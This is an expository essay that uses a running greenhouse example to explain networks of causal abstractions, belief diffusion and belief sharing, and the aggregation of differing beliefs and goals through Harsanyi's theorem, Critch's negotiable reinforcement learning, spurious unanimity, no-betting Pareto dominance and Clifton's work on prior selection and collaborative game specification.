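Suppose that each kilowatt warms the left bench by 1 degree and the right bench by 3. Setting the left heater to 2 kilowatts and the right to 4 warms the benches by 2 and 12 degrees, an average of 7. Swapping the settings warms them by 4 and 6 degrees, an average of 5. The average power is 3 kilowatts both times, so no equation for Ben's model can give both results, and averaging is not interventionally consistent. Past records might not reveal the problem. If the right heater had always run at twice the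 power of the left one, multiplying the average power by 7/3 would have given the correct average warming every night.

An abstraction can also leave variables out. Although Ada and Ben disagree about whether heating prevents mould, they could share a smaller model of only ventilation and mould, provided the heater is normally off. They could use it to plan when to open the vents, but not to decide whether to turn on the heater.

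### Maps along a network

D'Acunto and Battiloro connect many agents with a structure called a network sheaf. It attaches causal knowledge to each agent and a simpler shared model to each link between two agents, with a map from each agent to each of its links. Two agents can have a link only if some model is an interventionally consistent abstraction of both agents' models. A companion structure, the network cosheaf, has maps from the links back to the agents. To inform Ben, Ada maps her distribution to their link, and Ben maps the result into his own variables.

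This usually loses information. If Ada sends an average rise of 6 degrees to a third grower who also tracks both benches, he can't recover her figures of 4 and 8. He might fill in 6 for each bench, or any other pair with the same average.

More causal knowledge can be lost when it passes along a chain of agents. In one of D'Acunto and Battiloro's examples, subject A has three variables, B has five and C has three. A and B communicate through a shared variable that summarises two of A's variables and B's first three. B and C communicate through another that summarises B's last three variables and two of C's. Only B's third variable belongs to both summaries, so everything C learns about A has to pass through it. If A and C were also connected by another route, C could receive a different version of the same knowledge. Designers can also lose information deliberately, for example by choosing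 maps that remove private information.

A global section assigns each agent one distribution so that the two agents on every link send that link the same result. If Ada expects rises of 4 and 8 degrees and Ben expects an average of 6, they have a global section. If Ben expects an average of 5 because he thinks the fuel will run low, they don't, even though they agree on how power affects temperature. Agents with a global section agree, but they may all be wrong. In the first example, Ada and Ben would still have a global section if both heaters were broken.

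### Correcting a disagreement

Ada and Ben could remove the disagreement by repeatedly adjusting their figures, a process called diffusion. The papers on this framework apply diffusion to probability distributions, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. Ada holds (4, 8), which averages 6, and Ben holds 5 for the average, so the gap is 6 − 5 = 1.

At each step, Ada and Ben change every figure in the direction that reduces the gap. The size of each change is the step size times the gap times the figure's effect on the gap. Here the step size is 0.5 and the gap is 1. Changing Ben's figure by 1 changes the gap by 1, so his figure moves up by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. Changing one of Ada's figures by 1 changes her average, and therefore the gap, by only 0.5, so each of her figures moves down by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25.

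| Step | Ada's figures | Ada's average | Ben's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 8) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | (3.75, 7.75) | 5.75 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (3.69, 7.69) | 5.69 | 5.63 | 0.06 |
| Limit | (3.67, 7.67) | 5.67 | 5.67 | 0 |

Ada keeps her difference of 4 degrees between the benches because Ben has no opinion about it. The final average is closer to her original figure than to his because a change in either of her bench figures moves her average by only half as much, not because she had better evidence. With a step size of 0.5, each step reduces the gap to a quarter of its previous size, but with a step size of 2, each step would double the gap and reverse its direction.

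### When can the whole network agree?

In 2025, D'Acunto and Battiloro left open which processes lead to global sections. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* answers this for a narrower class of networks, in which one agent's model on each link is an abstraction of the other's more detailed model. Every detailed variable belongs to exactly one group, and each abstract variable is a weighted sum of the variables in its group. The same weights translate abstract values back into detailed ones.

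Such a network is consistent if translating any coarse value into the detailed model and back returns the original value. This requires the squares of the weights in each group to add up to 1. With two equally weighted benches, each weight is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Ada's (4, 8) becomes a coarse value of 12/√2, or about 8.49. Translating that value into the detailed model gives (6, 6), and translating (6, 6) into the coarse model gives 8.49 again.

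A global section is also harder to reach in these networks, because the detailed agent's distribution has to equal the translation of the coarse agent's. An average of 6 translates to (6, 6), so Ada's (4, 8) no longer agrees with it. Smoothness is the paper's term for the weaker kind of agreement, in which only the coarse values have to match.

A global section requires consistent links and also some values, not all zero, that satisfy every link at once. Suppose Ada has links to Ben, who weights the two benches equally, and to Cleo, who gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Ada agrees with Ben only if her two figures are equal, and with Cleo only if they are in the ratio 3 to 4. Only (0, 0) meets both conditions, although each link is consistent on its own.

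The agents can agree on at most as many independent quantities as the coarsest model has variables. They reach this maximum if and only if the network has a route from the agent with that model to every other agent, with each link leading to a more detailed model.

*Networks of Causal Abstractions* proves that diffusion converges to a global section under four conditions:

- Every agent has a direct or indirect connection to every other.
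- The network is consistent.
- A global section exists.
- Each agent gives some weight to its own current distribution at every step.

Agents in these networks mix probability distributions instead of adjusting single figures as Ada and Ben did above. Suppose Ada is certain of (4, 8), Ben is certain of an average of 5, and each keeps a weight of 0.75 on their own distribution. After one step, Ada gives a probability of 0.75 to (4, 8) and 0.25 to (5, 5), the translation of Ben's figure. Ben gives 0.75 to an average of 5 and 0.25 to an average of 6. If they continue, Ada's probability for (4, 8) shrinks towards zero. In the end, both give an equal chance to averages of 5 and 6, and Ada expects both benches to warm by the same amount. They agree, but they haven't found out which average is right, and Ada has lost what she knew about the individual benches.

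The paper's own example has a similar result. One agent has a detailed model with three variables, and two others have coarse models with two variables each. Both coarse models start as exact abstractions of the detailed one, so the coarse agents have nothing to correct at their level. But these two agents aren't linked to each other, and only one independent quantity satisfies both of their links to the detailed agent. After 100 steps, each agent's distribution has collapsed onto a single line. A team that wanted to keep its specialists' detailed knowledge would do better to aim for smoothness.

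Like averaging probabilities, mixing distributions can also make two events dependent when every agent thinks they are independent. D'Acunto and Battiloro claim that if a causal model can produce several distributions, it can also produce any mixture of them under some intervention. But their proof averages the model's equations, which isn't the same as mixing its distributions. If one intervention sets humidity to 40% and another sets it to 80%, an equal mixture gives 40% on half the nights and 80% on the rest, while the averaged equation gives 60% every night.

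*Networks of Causal Abstractions* states that ordinary causal models can't represent the mixtures that diffusion produces. Its agents therefore hold mixtures of causal models, in which a hidden variable determines which model applies. For instance, one model might apply on still nights and another on windy ones.

Someone also has to choose the weights. According to the paper, a controller could set a suspicious agent's outgoing weight to zero so that the agent can't contaminate the others, or raise the weight to pull the whole network towards that agent. This gives the controller much the same power as the policymaker who decides how far to trust each expert when merging models.

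### Learning the maps

In the greenhouse, Ada and Ben know that averaging translates her model into his. Other agents may have to learn the translation from data. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* offers a method that doesn't require any of the following:

- complete causal models
- the models' causal graphs
- the form of their equations
- data from interventions
- observations that the agents made at the same time

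The method needs each agent's probability distribution and, in the main experiments, a list of which detailed variables belong to each coarse variable. It then searches for links and weights in three steps.

First, a quick test rules out pairs of agents whose distributions vary in incompatible ways. It compares the eigenvalues of their covariance matrices, which measure how much each distribution varies along its main directions. If a detailed model with three variables has eigenvalues of 1, 4 and 9, a coarse model with two variables must have one eigenvalue between 1 and 4 and another between 4 and 9. A coarse model with eigenvalues of 5 and 6 therefore can't be an abstraction of the detailed model.

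Second, for each remaining pair, the algorithm searches for weights that make the translated detailed distribution match the coarse one. Both distributions are Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell-shaped distributions. The algorithm alternates between identifying which parts of the two mixtures correspond and improving the weights. It can get stuck on a poor solution, so it restarts from several random points.

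Third, the algorithm doesn't need to test every pair of models separately, because abstractions combine. If B's model is an abstraction of A's and C's is an abstraction of B's, then C's is also an abstraction of A's.

D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026), in *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks*, developed a faster method called SPECTRAL for models with only one bell-shaped distribution each. It searches for weights that align the main directions of the translated distribution with those of the coarse one, and calculates each update directly instead of running another search within each step. It also requires the groups to be specified in advance.

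The researchers tested both methods on artificial data with known maps, in which 12 detailed variables became 2, 4 or 6 coarse ones. The translated distributions matched well in every case, but the true weights were harder to recover with only 2 coarse variables because more sets of weights fitted the data. In a separate test of the mixture method, they withheld the groups and tried every way of dividing 6 variables into 2 groups. The mismatch fell below 0.0001 with the correct groups, but never below 0.1 when no true abstraction existed.

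The algorithm was also tested on recovering whole networks of ten agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, with 30 sets of distributions for each. It never reported a link that didn't exist. It missed some real links, but fewer with up to 50 attempts per pair than with up to 10. The star needed fewer attempts than the chain. The agents' distributions already formed global sections, so this test shows that the algorithm can reconstruct an existing agreement but not that it can help agents who disagree.

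Learning a map without data from interventions is convenient, but a close match between observed distributions doesn't show that the map preserves the effects of interventions. For example, if the heaters warm the benches by different amounts but have always run in the same proportion, averaging fits the records but fails once someone changes the settings. Agents who plan to act on a learned map would therefore have to test it with at least a few interventions.

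The method also requires the maps to be linear, so they can't represent a threshold effect, such as mould that appears only above 85% humidity. On each link, one agent's model must be an abstraction of the other's. That excludes two specialists who each know details the other lacks, although D'Acunto and Battiloro's original framework lets them communicate through a simpler shared model.

### A five-agent trading system

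*Networks of Causal Abstractions* applies the method to a simulated trading system with five agents. The data are daily returns for American industries from 1926 to 2025, available as either 5 broad portfolios or 10 narrower ones. The coarsest agent invests only in the broad portfolios, while the others also use narrower ones.

The researchers built the coarsest agent's causal knowledge from three market scenarios. They learned a causal model for a downturn from 2022 data (given a probability of 0.3), for a mixed market from 2023 data (0.6) and for an upturn from 2020 data (0.1). They then generated the other four agents' knowledge by translating the coarsest agent's, so all five agreed from the start. Given these distributions and the groups of industries, the algorithm found every link and correctly matched the scenarios between agents. The weights it learned differed slightly from the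 true ones.

These small differences visibly changed the agents' investments, which they chose by weighing expected returns against risk. With the true weights, agent 2 put 35% of its money into one group of three narrow portfolios and 65% into another group of three, divided equally within each group. With the learned weights, it put nearly the same totals into the two groups but chose only one portfolio from each.

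The paper calls the difference largely superficial because the totals for the groups are similar. This is reasonable within the model, where Agent 2's knowledge comes entirely from the coarsest agent. The three portfolios in a group therefore always rise and fall together, and spreading money among them doesn't reduce risk. Real industries don't always rise and fall together, so an investor with about 65% in one of them would take more risk than one who divided that share among three. The paper didn't test the strategies by trading on market data, and it notes that their real performance could differ.

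The researchers also used the system to infer beliefs from choices. They took five imaginary investors who divide their money equally among the available portfolios, and searched for the outlook the coarsest agent would need for those investments to be the best choice.

### Exchanging beliefs under a common model

Agents that have the same model can share beliefs without translating them. In active inference, the approach that Maisto and colleagues used for the maze, a generative model specifies how likely each observation is under each possible state of the world. If Ada and Ben have the same generative model but see different things, they can send each other their beliefs, and the receiver updates on the message as it would on any other observation.

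*Belief sharing: a blessing or a curse* (2024) shows that agents can create echo chambers and self-doubt when they simply send their posterior beliefs, meaning their beliefs after taking all their observations into account. The paper proposes another way to turn beliefs into messages, which reduces both problems.

A small calculation shows how an echo chamber can form. Suppose Ada and Ben both start with 1:1 odds of frost. Ada sees a clear sky, which is twice as likely if frost is coming as if it isn't, so her odds become 2:1. Ben sees nothing. They then take turns sending each other their current odds, and the receiver multiplies their own odds by the odds they receive, as if those came from new, independent evidence.

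| Event | Ada's odds of frost | Ben's odds of frost |
|---|---|---|
| Ada sees the clear sky | 2:1 | 1:1 |
| Ada sends 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| Ben sends 2:1 | 4:1 | 2:1 |
| Ada sends 4:1 | 4:1 | 8:1 |
| Ben sends 8:1 | 32:1 | 8:1 |

After four messages, Ada's probability of frost has risen from 0.67 to 0.97, although neither of them has seen anything new. Ben's first reply contained only her own observation, and she counted it again. If the clear sky was misleading, the error is now hard to correct. Suppose Ada then reads a thermometer, and the reading is four times as likely without frost as with it. Combined with the clear sky, this reading should bring her odds of frost to 1:2, a probability of 0.33. Instead, her odds fall from 32:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89.

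Ada and Ben can prevent this by sending only what their own observations add. Ada sends a factor of 2 once, and Ben sends nothing because he has seen nothing. Both then hold odds of 2:1, however long they talk. This works only if their observations are independent. If both had heard the same radio forecast and each sent a factor of 2 for it, they would still count it twice and reach 4:1.

Diffusion has the opposite weakness. Averaging two probabilities of 0.67 gives 0.67, so repeated messages don't make the agents more confident. But if Ada and Ben had each reached 0.67 from independent clues, the two clues together would justify odds of 4:1, or a probability of 0.8, and averaging would still give 0.67. To choose between averaging and multiplying, they need to know whether their beliefs come from the same evidence. They can't work this out from the probabilities alone, so each agent also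 has to tell the other what it observed.

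## What should the group do when its members differ in both goals and beliefs?

Suppose Ada and Ben disagree about mould and frost, and about what to plant in the spring. They hand both decisions to one program that runs the greenhouse. Before they switch it on, they have to settle how much it should favour each grower's goals and whose causal model it should use.

If the members agreed on the facts, a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 would answer most of the question. It assumes that the group and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and that everyone accepts the same probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes the remaining condition: the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members'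 utility functions.

The table applies this to the four planting packages Ada and Ben bargained over earlier. Each of the last four columns shows the weighted sum for a different value of Ada's weight. Ben's weight is 1 minus hers.

| Package | Ada | Ben | Weight 0.8 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seedlings | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Mostly seedlings | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
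| Mostly tomatoes | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| All tomatoes | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 8.4 |

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Ada and Ben could choose them by Nash bargaining, which gave each of them 6.5 from this list and so corresponds to equal weights.

### One policy for two models

The theorem doesn't cover growers who give the same event different probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what replaces it when two players with different models and utility functions build one machine to act for both. The players have to choose a policy, a rule that gives the machine an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Each player judges policies by their own model and utility function, and they want a policy that is Pareto optimal by those judgements.

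The derivation has four steps:

1. Every policy gives a pair of numbers, Ada's expected utility by her model and Ben's by his. The machine can also toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, so every point on the line between two achievable pairs is achievable too. The achievable pairs therefore form a region with no dents, and Pareto optimal policies lie on its outer edge. For any such policy there is a weight w for which no other policy has a higher value of w × Ada's expected utility + (1 − w) × Ben's.
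2. Now imagine a hidden coin that lands on Ada's side with probability w. If it does, the world works as Ada's model describes and the machine earns Ada's utility. Otherwise the world follows Ben's model and the machine earns Ben's utility. The machine's expected earnings in this imaginary world equal the weighted sum in step 1. A Pareto optimal policy is therefore an ordinary optimal policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed.
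3. Such an agent learns about the coin from what it observes. It applies Bayes' rule, with the probability that each player's model gave to the observations as the likelihood. Both models take the machine's own actions as interventions, so its choices don't count as evidence for either player.
4. At each moment the machine takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, each calculated from that player's own model. The weights are the updated ones from step 3.

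Suppose the greenhouse heater is away for repair, so the program has to ventilate on the next two cold nights. Ada's model gives the crop a 0.8 chance of surviving each night, and Ben's gives it 0.4. The growers start with equal weights, and the crop survives both nights.

| | Ada's product | Ben's product | Ada's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First crop saved | 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
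| Second crop saved | 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.53 | 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.13 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

A loss on the first night would instead have lowered Ada's weight to 1/4, because her model gave a loss a probability of 0.2 and Ben's gave it 0.6.

If both growers care only about saving the crop and value it at 10, this procedure is ordinary Bayesian averaging. The weighted sum for any plan is 10 times the weighted average of the growers' probabilities that it will save the crop, and the weights change exactly as the probabilities of two rival hypotheses would. Suppose the heater is available again on the third night. Ventilating now has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 of saving the crop, and heating has 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two plans were tied before two nights of results changed the weights.

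The starting weights act as the prior, even though they came from bargaining rather than evidence. If Ben had bargained for a weight of 0.9, his model would have started as the 9 to 1 favourite only because he was in a strong position. Each saved crop doubles the odds in Ada's favour, so it would take four in a row for her model to overtake his.

When the growers' goals differ, Ada's success as a forecaster also gives her goals more influence. With a weight of 0.8 for Ada, the program plants only seedlings in the spring, even though her better mould predictions have no bearing on whether seedlings are worth more than tomatoes. Critch admits that the hidden coin is a fiction that ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose utility ought to count. The growers still have to accept this link if they want a Pareto optimal policy, because such a policy includes a bet they both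 want to make.

### Bets inside agreements

Suppose Ada is 90% sure there will be no frost tonight, Ben is 90% sure there will be, and they have a prize worth 10 to share. An even split gives each 5. If the whole prize goes to whoever is right about the frost, each expects 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both therefore prefer the bet, so the even split isn't Pareto optimal by their own estimates.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows with an example that fixed weights can't produce such an agreement. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake when it arrives. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, although neither cares about its colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects a value of 27. A robot with fixed weights ignores the colour,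 except possibly to break ties. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the owner with more weight. Whatever the weights, at least one owner expects no more than 20.

The planting decision works the same way. With no heater, the program will ventilate on both nights whatever the growers agree to, so the two nights affect the planting only by changing the weights. The next table shows how the shifting weights affect the planting and how likely each grower considers each result beforehand. With one saved crop, two packages tie, and here the program breaks the tie by planting mostly tomatoes.

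| Crops saved | Ada's final weight | Planting | Worth to Ada | Worth to Ben | Ada's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.8 | All seedlings | 10 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| One | 0.4 | Mostly tomatoes | 6 | 7 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| None | 0.1 | All tomatoes | 3 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Ada expects 0.64 × 10 + 0.32 × 6 + 0.04 × 3 = 8.44 from this arrangement, and Ben expects 6.92. Both expect more than the 6.5 each would get from the Nash bargain, so both growers would sign.

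A Pareto optimal agreement may still be unacceptable. A policy that serves only Ada can be Pareto optimal, and Critch notes that the weights may produce a policy that gives one player less than the disagreement outcome would. Equal weights also don't settle the choice between mostly seedlings and mostly tomatoes, which tie at 6.5, so the players may need to agree on more than the weights.

### A test on a frozen lake

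Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, turned the theorem into a working program and ran it in a simple simulation where an agent walks across a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach squares marked 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach squares marked 2 and believes each move fails with probability 0.2, sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. Desai and colleagues calculated the policy with point-based value iteration, which finds the best actions for a sample of possible weights (331 here) instead of all of them.

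In the first run, every move worked. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight moves it turned towards goal 1. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of Principal 1 by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so eight of them multiply the odds by about 6. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Failure was impossible under Principal 1's model, so Principal 1's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A weight of zero stays at zero, so a principal with an overconfident model can permanently lose all influence over the goal after a single surprise.

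Desai and colleagues also examined whether the losing principal might want to quit. At each point in the two runs, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times using that principal's model. Principal 2 would have expected a good chance of success until the agent turned at the ninth frame, when its expected reward fell sharply. Principal 1 would have stopped expecting success at the first slip. A losing principal who can still withdraw the agent has a reason to do so when its prospects collapse. A robot that loses a coin toss and then has to help with a goal it doesn't share has a similar reason to quit.

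In two runs in a small grid, the program behaved as the theorem predicts, but these runs don't show whether anyone would accept such an arrangement. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* objected that people often prefer a fair outcome to one that is Pareto optimal but unfair, and doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough. Another reviewer pointed out that the program doesn't really do reinforcement learning, because it calculates its policy from models it already has instead of learning from rewards.

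### Is unanimity enough?

The bet on the frost can't be good for both growers. If the true probability of frost is p, the bet is worth 10 × (1 − p) to Ada and 10 × p to Ben. Those add up to 10, the same total as the even split, so if one of them gets more than 5 on average, the other gets less. They both want the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the probability of frost. In the cake example, the bet also lowers the total value, since the two halves are worth 40 together and a whole cake is worth only 30 to whoever gets it.

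In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement spurious unanimity when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his example, a poor country could have a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Half the population wants the old way of life to disappear and thinks the bridge will end it. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an outside body shouldn't pay for the bridge just because everyone wants it, since the decision would have to rest on people's reasons, and those conflict.

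Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give a starker case in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5. Each prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%, and both men put theirs at 85% or more. They can't both be right, because their chances add up to more than 100%. If the men were evenly matched, the duel would be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 to each.

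Spurious unanimity also lies behind an impossibility theorem that Mongin proved in 1995. It concerns an observer who must form a group preference from the members' preferences and meet two conditions:

- The observer is rational in the same way as the members, with one set of probabilities and one utility function.
- Whenever all the members prefer one option to another, so does the observer.

If the members differ enough in both beliefs and utilities, the observer can meet these conditions only by copying one member's probabilities or one member's utility function. Under a stronger version of the second condition, no observer can meet them.

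The reverse of the frost bet gives Ada the prize if there is a frost and Ben the prize if there isn't. Each grower expects 9 from the original bet and 1 from the reverse, so the observer has to prefer the original. If q is the observer's probability of no frost, and a and b are the values the observer puts on Ada and Ben getting the prize, then the original bet is worth qa + (1 − q)b and the reverse is worth qb + (1 − q)a. The difference, (2q − 1)(a − b), is positive only if both factors are positive or both are negative. The observer must therefore think that frost is unlikely and want Ada to win, or think that frost is likely and want Ben to win. An observer who favours neither grower is indifferent between the bets and violates the second condition.

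Critch's machine avoids the theorem because it doesn't meet the first condition, a single utility function that stays the same in all weather. It puts more value on Ada's winning if there is no frost and on Ben's winning if there is. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the growers' shared wish to bet deserves respect, which the theorem doesn't determine.

### Weaker conditions

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler weaken the second condition so that the group has to follow the members only when they compare options whose outcomes they all assign the same probabilities. This weaker condition still implies that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and that its probabilities must be a weighted sum of theirs. The condition alone doesn't prevent one member from getting all the weight.

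A greenhouse program built this way would have separate weights for beliefs and goals. It could start with equal weights on the two models and raise the weight on Ada's to 4/5 after two saved crops, as Bayes' rule requires, while keeping the weight on her planting preferences at 1/2. It would choose well between vents and heater but wouldn't favour Ada's planting preferences because she was right about mould. The drawback is that each grower would beforehand expect 6.5 from the planting instead of 8.44 or 6.92.

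Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add a test instead of giving the group a single set of probabilities. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if it passes two requirements:

- Everyone prefers it, apart from people to whom the choice makes no difference.
- There is at least one probability distribution that, if they all held it, would still lead them all to prefer it.

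The second requirement rules out a bet in which Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the probability at 2/3 and Bill at 1/3, and they couldn't both expect to gain if they held the same probability. Agnes and Barry disagree even more, but their deal meets the requirement. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She gives it a 0.9 chance of success. Barry gives it only 0.3, but he is willing to provide the $1 million for half the profit because he expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $800,000. The deal would suit both of them if they shared his probability or hers, because its purpose is to share a risk and not to exploit their disagreement.

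The planting arrangement fails this test. Every package in the list is worth 12 or 13 to the two growers together, so their expected total can't exceed 13 under any shared probabilities. They therefore can't both expect more than the 6.5 each gets from the Nash bargain. An agreement to ventilate instead of letting the crop die passes, since both growers gain as long as ventilating has some chance of working.

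Both proposals allow trades that come from different tastes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler see nothing wrong when someone who prefers apples swaps fruit with someone who prefers bananas, because a taste can't be mistaken. Mongin is stricter and finds spurious unanimity even where everyone knows the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some people want only the first effect and others want only the second, but each group supports the bridge despite the effect it dislikes. Mongin thinks their shared support still doesn't oblige an observer to agree.

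These results all assume that people have exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) instead gives each person a set of possible probabilities, and proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respect for the members' tastes even when all of them share the same set.

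### The reply from contract design

Mongin asks what an outside observer should conclude from a shared preference, while Critch and Russell ask what contract two parties would be willing to sign. They expect that people with different beliefs who look for a Pareto optimal contract will write bets into it, whether or not they notice. Stating those bets openly might make the contract more attractive to both sides and the negotiation more likely to succeed. Critch and Russell are mainly concerned with two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. If sharing looks worse to either nation than building its own system, the two nations may race, leaving less time to make the systems safe.

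This is a good reason for Ada and Ben to allow some betting if they would otherwise split the greenhouse or let the crop die, but a weak one here, because both would already accept the Nash bargain without a bet. Critch and Russell add the condition that the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. If both crops survive, Ben is left with a greenhouse full of seedlings, worth 2 to him, when the bargain without a bet would have given him 6.5.

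The bet also affects people who didn't sign it. If Ada and Ben are programs acting for growers, the growers bear the loss when a program's confidence is misplaced. They have the same reason as Mongin's observer to examine the beliefs behind an agreement before approving it.

### Knowing what the other believes

Critch's result requires the players' beliefs to be common knowledge (like mutual belief, but for things that are known) and to have settled, so that neither player wants to revise them. Critch calls this assumption critical. Players who have just discovered that they disagree would normally learn something from the disagreement.

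Mongin's urn example shows how much they might learn. One in ten balls in an urn is white, and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Suppose both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 0.1, and the average is also 0.1. But someone who had drawn black would have answered 0.9, so anyone who hears both answers can tell that both balls were white. If the two people hear each other's answers, they both change their own to 1.

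Mongin uses the example to argue against any rule that requires a group to adopt a probability judgement just because all its members share it. The example therefore counts against Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's averaged probabilities, unless the members have first exchanged what they know.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Suppose it were common knowledge that Ada's probability of frost is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.6. In every situation compatible with this common knowledge, Ada's probability is 0.2 whatever evidence she has seen, so the average probability of frost over these situations is 0.2. The same argument applied to Ben gives an average of 0.6. With a single prior there can be only one average, so the two figures can't differ.

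Critch's players must therefore have started from different priors, or at least one of them doesn't reason as the theorem assumes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler take the large volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people keep disagreeing despite Aumann's theorem, and they suggest that some people may be using the wrong statistical model. That explanation makes Critch's setting realistic, but it also brings back the complaint about spurious unanimity, because a bet against someone with the wrong model still depends on that person's mistake.

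If Ada and Ben haven't yet shared their evidence, the theorem gives them a reason to share it before they bet. Suppose Ben doubts that ventilating will work because of a thermometer reading that Ada hasn't seen. A program that shifts its weights towards him when he turns out to be right rewards him for keeping the reading to himself. Critch suggests that Ada could instead give up some of her weight in exchange for the information, but leaves how to arrange such a trade to future work. Any such trade also requires Ada to trust Ben's account of what he saw and believes, and he may gain by misstating it.

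## What keeps an agent from misreporting its model?

In the cost dispute, Ada could gain by exaggerating heating's chance of success. Ben, who would have to buy the fuel, has a reason to claim that heating doesn't work. If he persuades her that its chance of success is 0.3 instead of 0.6, heating looks worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her, so she agrees to ventilate. Ben then gets 6 and Ada gets 4, instead of the 5 each would expect from a coin toss.

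Averaging their models wouldn't protect her from a false report by Ben. If both report honestly, her 0.6 and his 0.3 average to 0.45, and she still prefers heating. But Ben can claim 0.1, which lowers the average to 0.35, and she then agrees to ventilate.

Agents use causal models to calculate what each deal is worth and what happens if the talks fail, so what an agent reports about its model can affect the deal it gets. If Ben convinces Ada that his half of the crop would survive without a deal, his disagreement outcome appears better, and Nash's solution gives him more.

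### Failing to agree without lying

Agents can also fail to reach a good deal when nobody lies. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk calls one such failure the prior selection problem. Agents from different developers may start with different but reasonable prior probabilities about each other's private information.

Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* uses a threat as its example. Suppose Ben tells Ada that he will cut off the greenhouse's water unless she gives him part of her harvest. He may have bound himself to carry out the threat, or he may be bluffing. Ada would lose 4 if she gave in and 10 if the water were cut off, so she should give in if she thinks the probability that he has bound himself is above 4/10.

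Ada puts this probability at 0.2, but Ben thinks she puts it at 0.6. He binds himself to the threat because he expects her to give in. She refuses, and he cuts off the water, which is the worst outcome for both of them. This can happen whenever her probability is below 0.4 and his guess about it is above 0.4. If they shared a prior of 0.2, Ben would know that she would refuse, so he wouldn't make the threat. If they shared a prior of 0.6, he would make the threat and she would give in. A common prior therefore prevents Ben from carrying out the threat, but it doesn't prevent extortion.

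More evidence may not reconcile the two priors. Clifton argues that many models of another agent can fit the same data, especially when that agent has a reason to hide what it knows. The developers could avoid the problem by building a single agent together, as Critch's players do, or by coordinating the design of all their agents. A less demanding option is to agree on a procedure the agents will use in the conflicts that would do the most damage.

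### Collaborative game specification

Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes such a procedure. The agents agree on a game, meaning a model of who can do what and what each would get, and then use it to reach a deal. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent reports its model to the other, possibly with distortions.
2. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's report. If either rejects, both act as they would have without the procedure.
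3. If both accept, they combine the reports by a method they have agreed on, such as averaging.
4. They apply an agreed solution to the combined game, such as the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and act on it.

Clifton illustrates this with a noisy version of Chicken. In ordinary Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both do worst if neither does. The cost dispute becomes a game of Chicken if Ada can insist on heating or give way, and Ben can insist on ventilating or give way. If both insist, the crop dies. Suppose that if both give way, they start late and get 3 each. In each pair of payoffs below, Ada's comes first.

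| | Ben insists | Ben gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ada insists | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Ada gives way | 4, 6 | 3, 3 |

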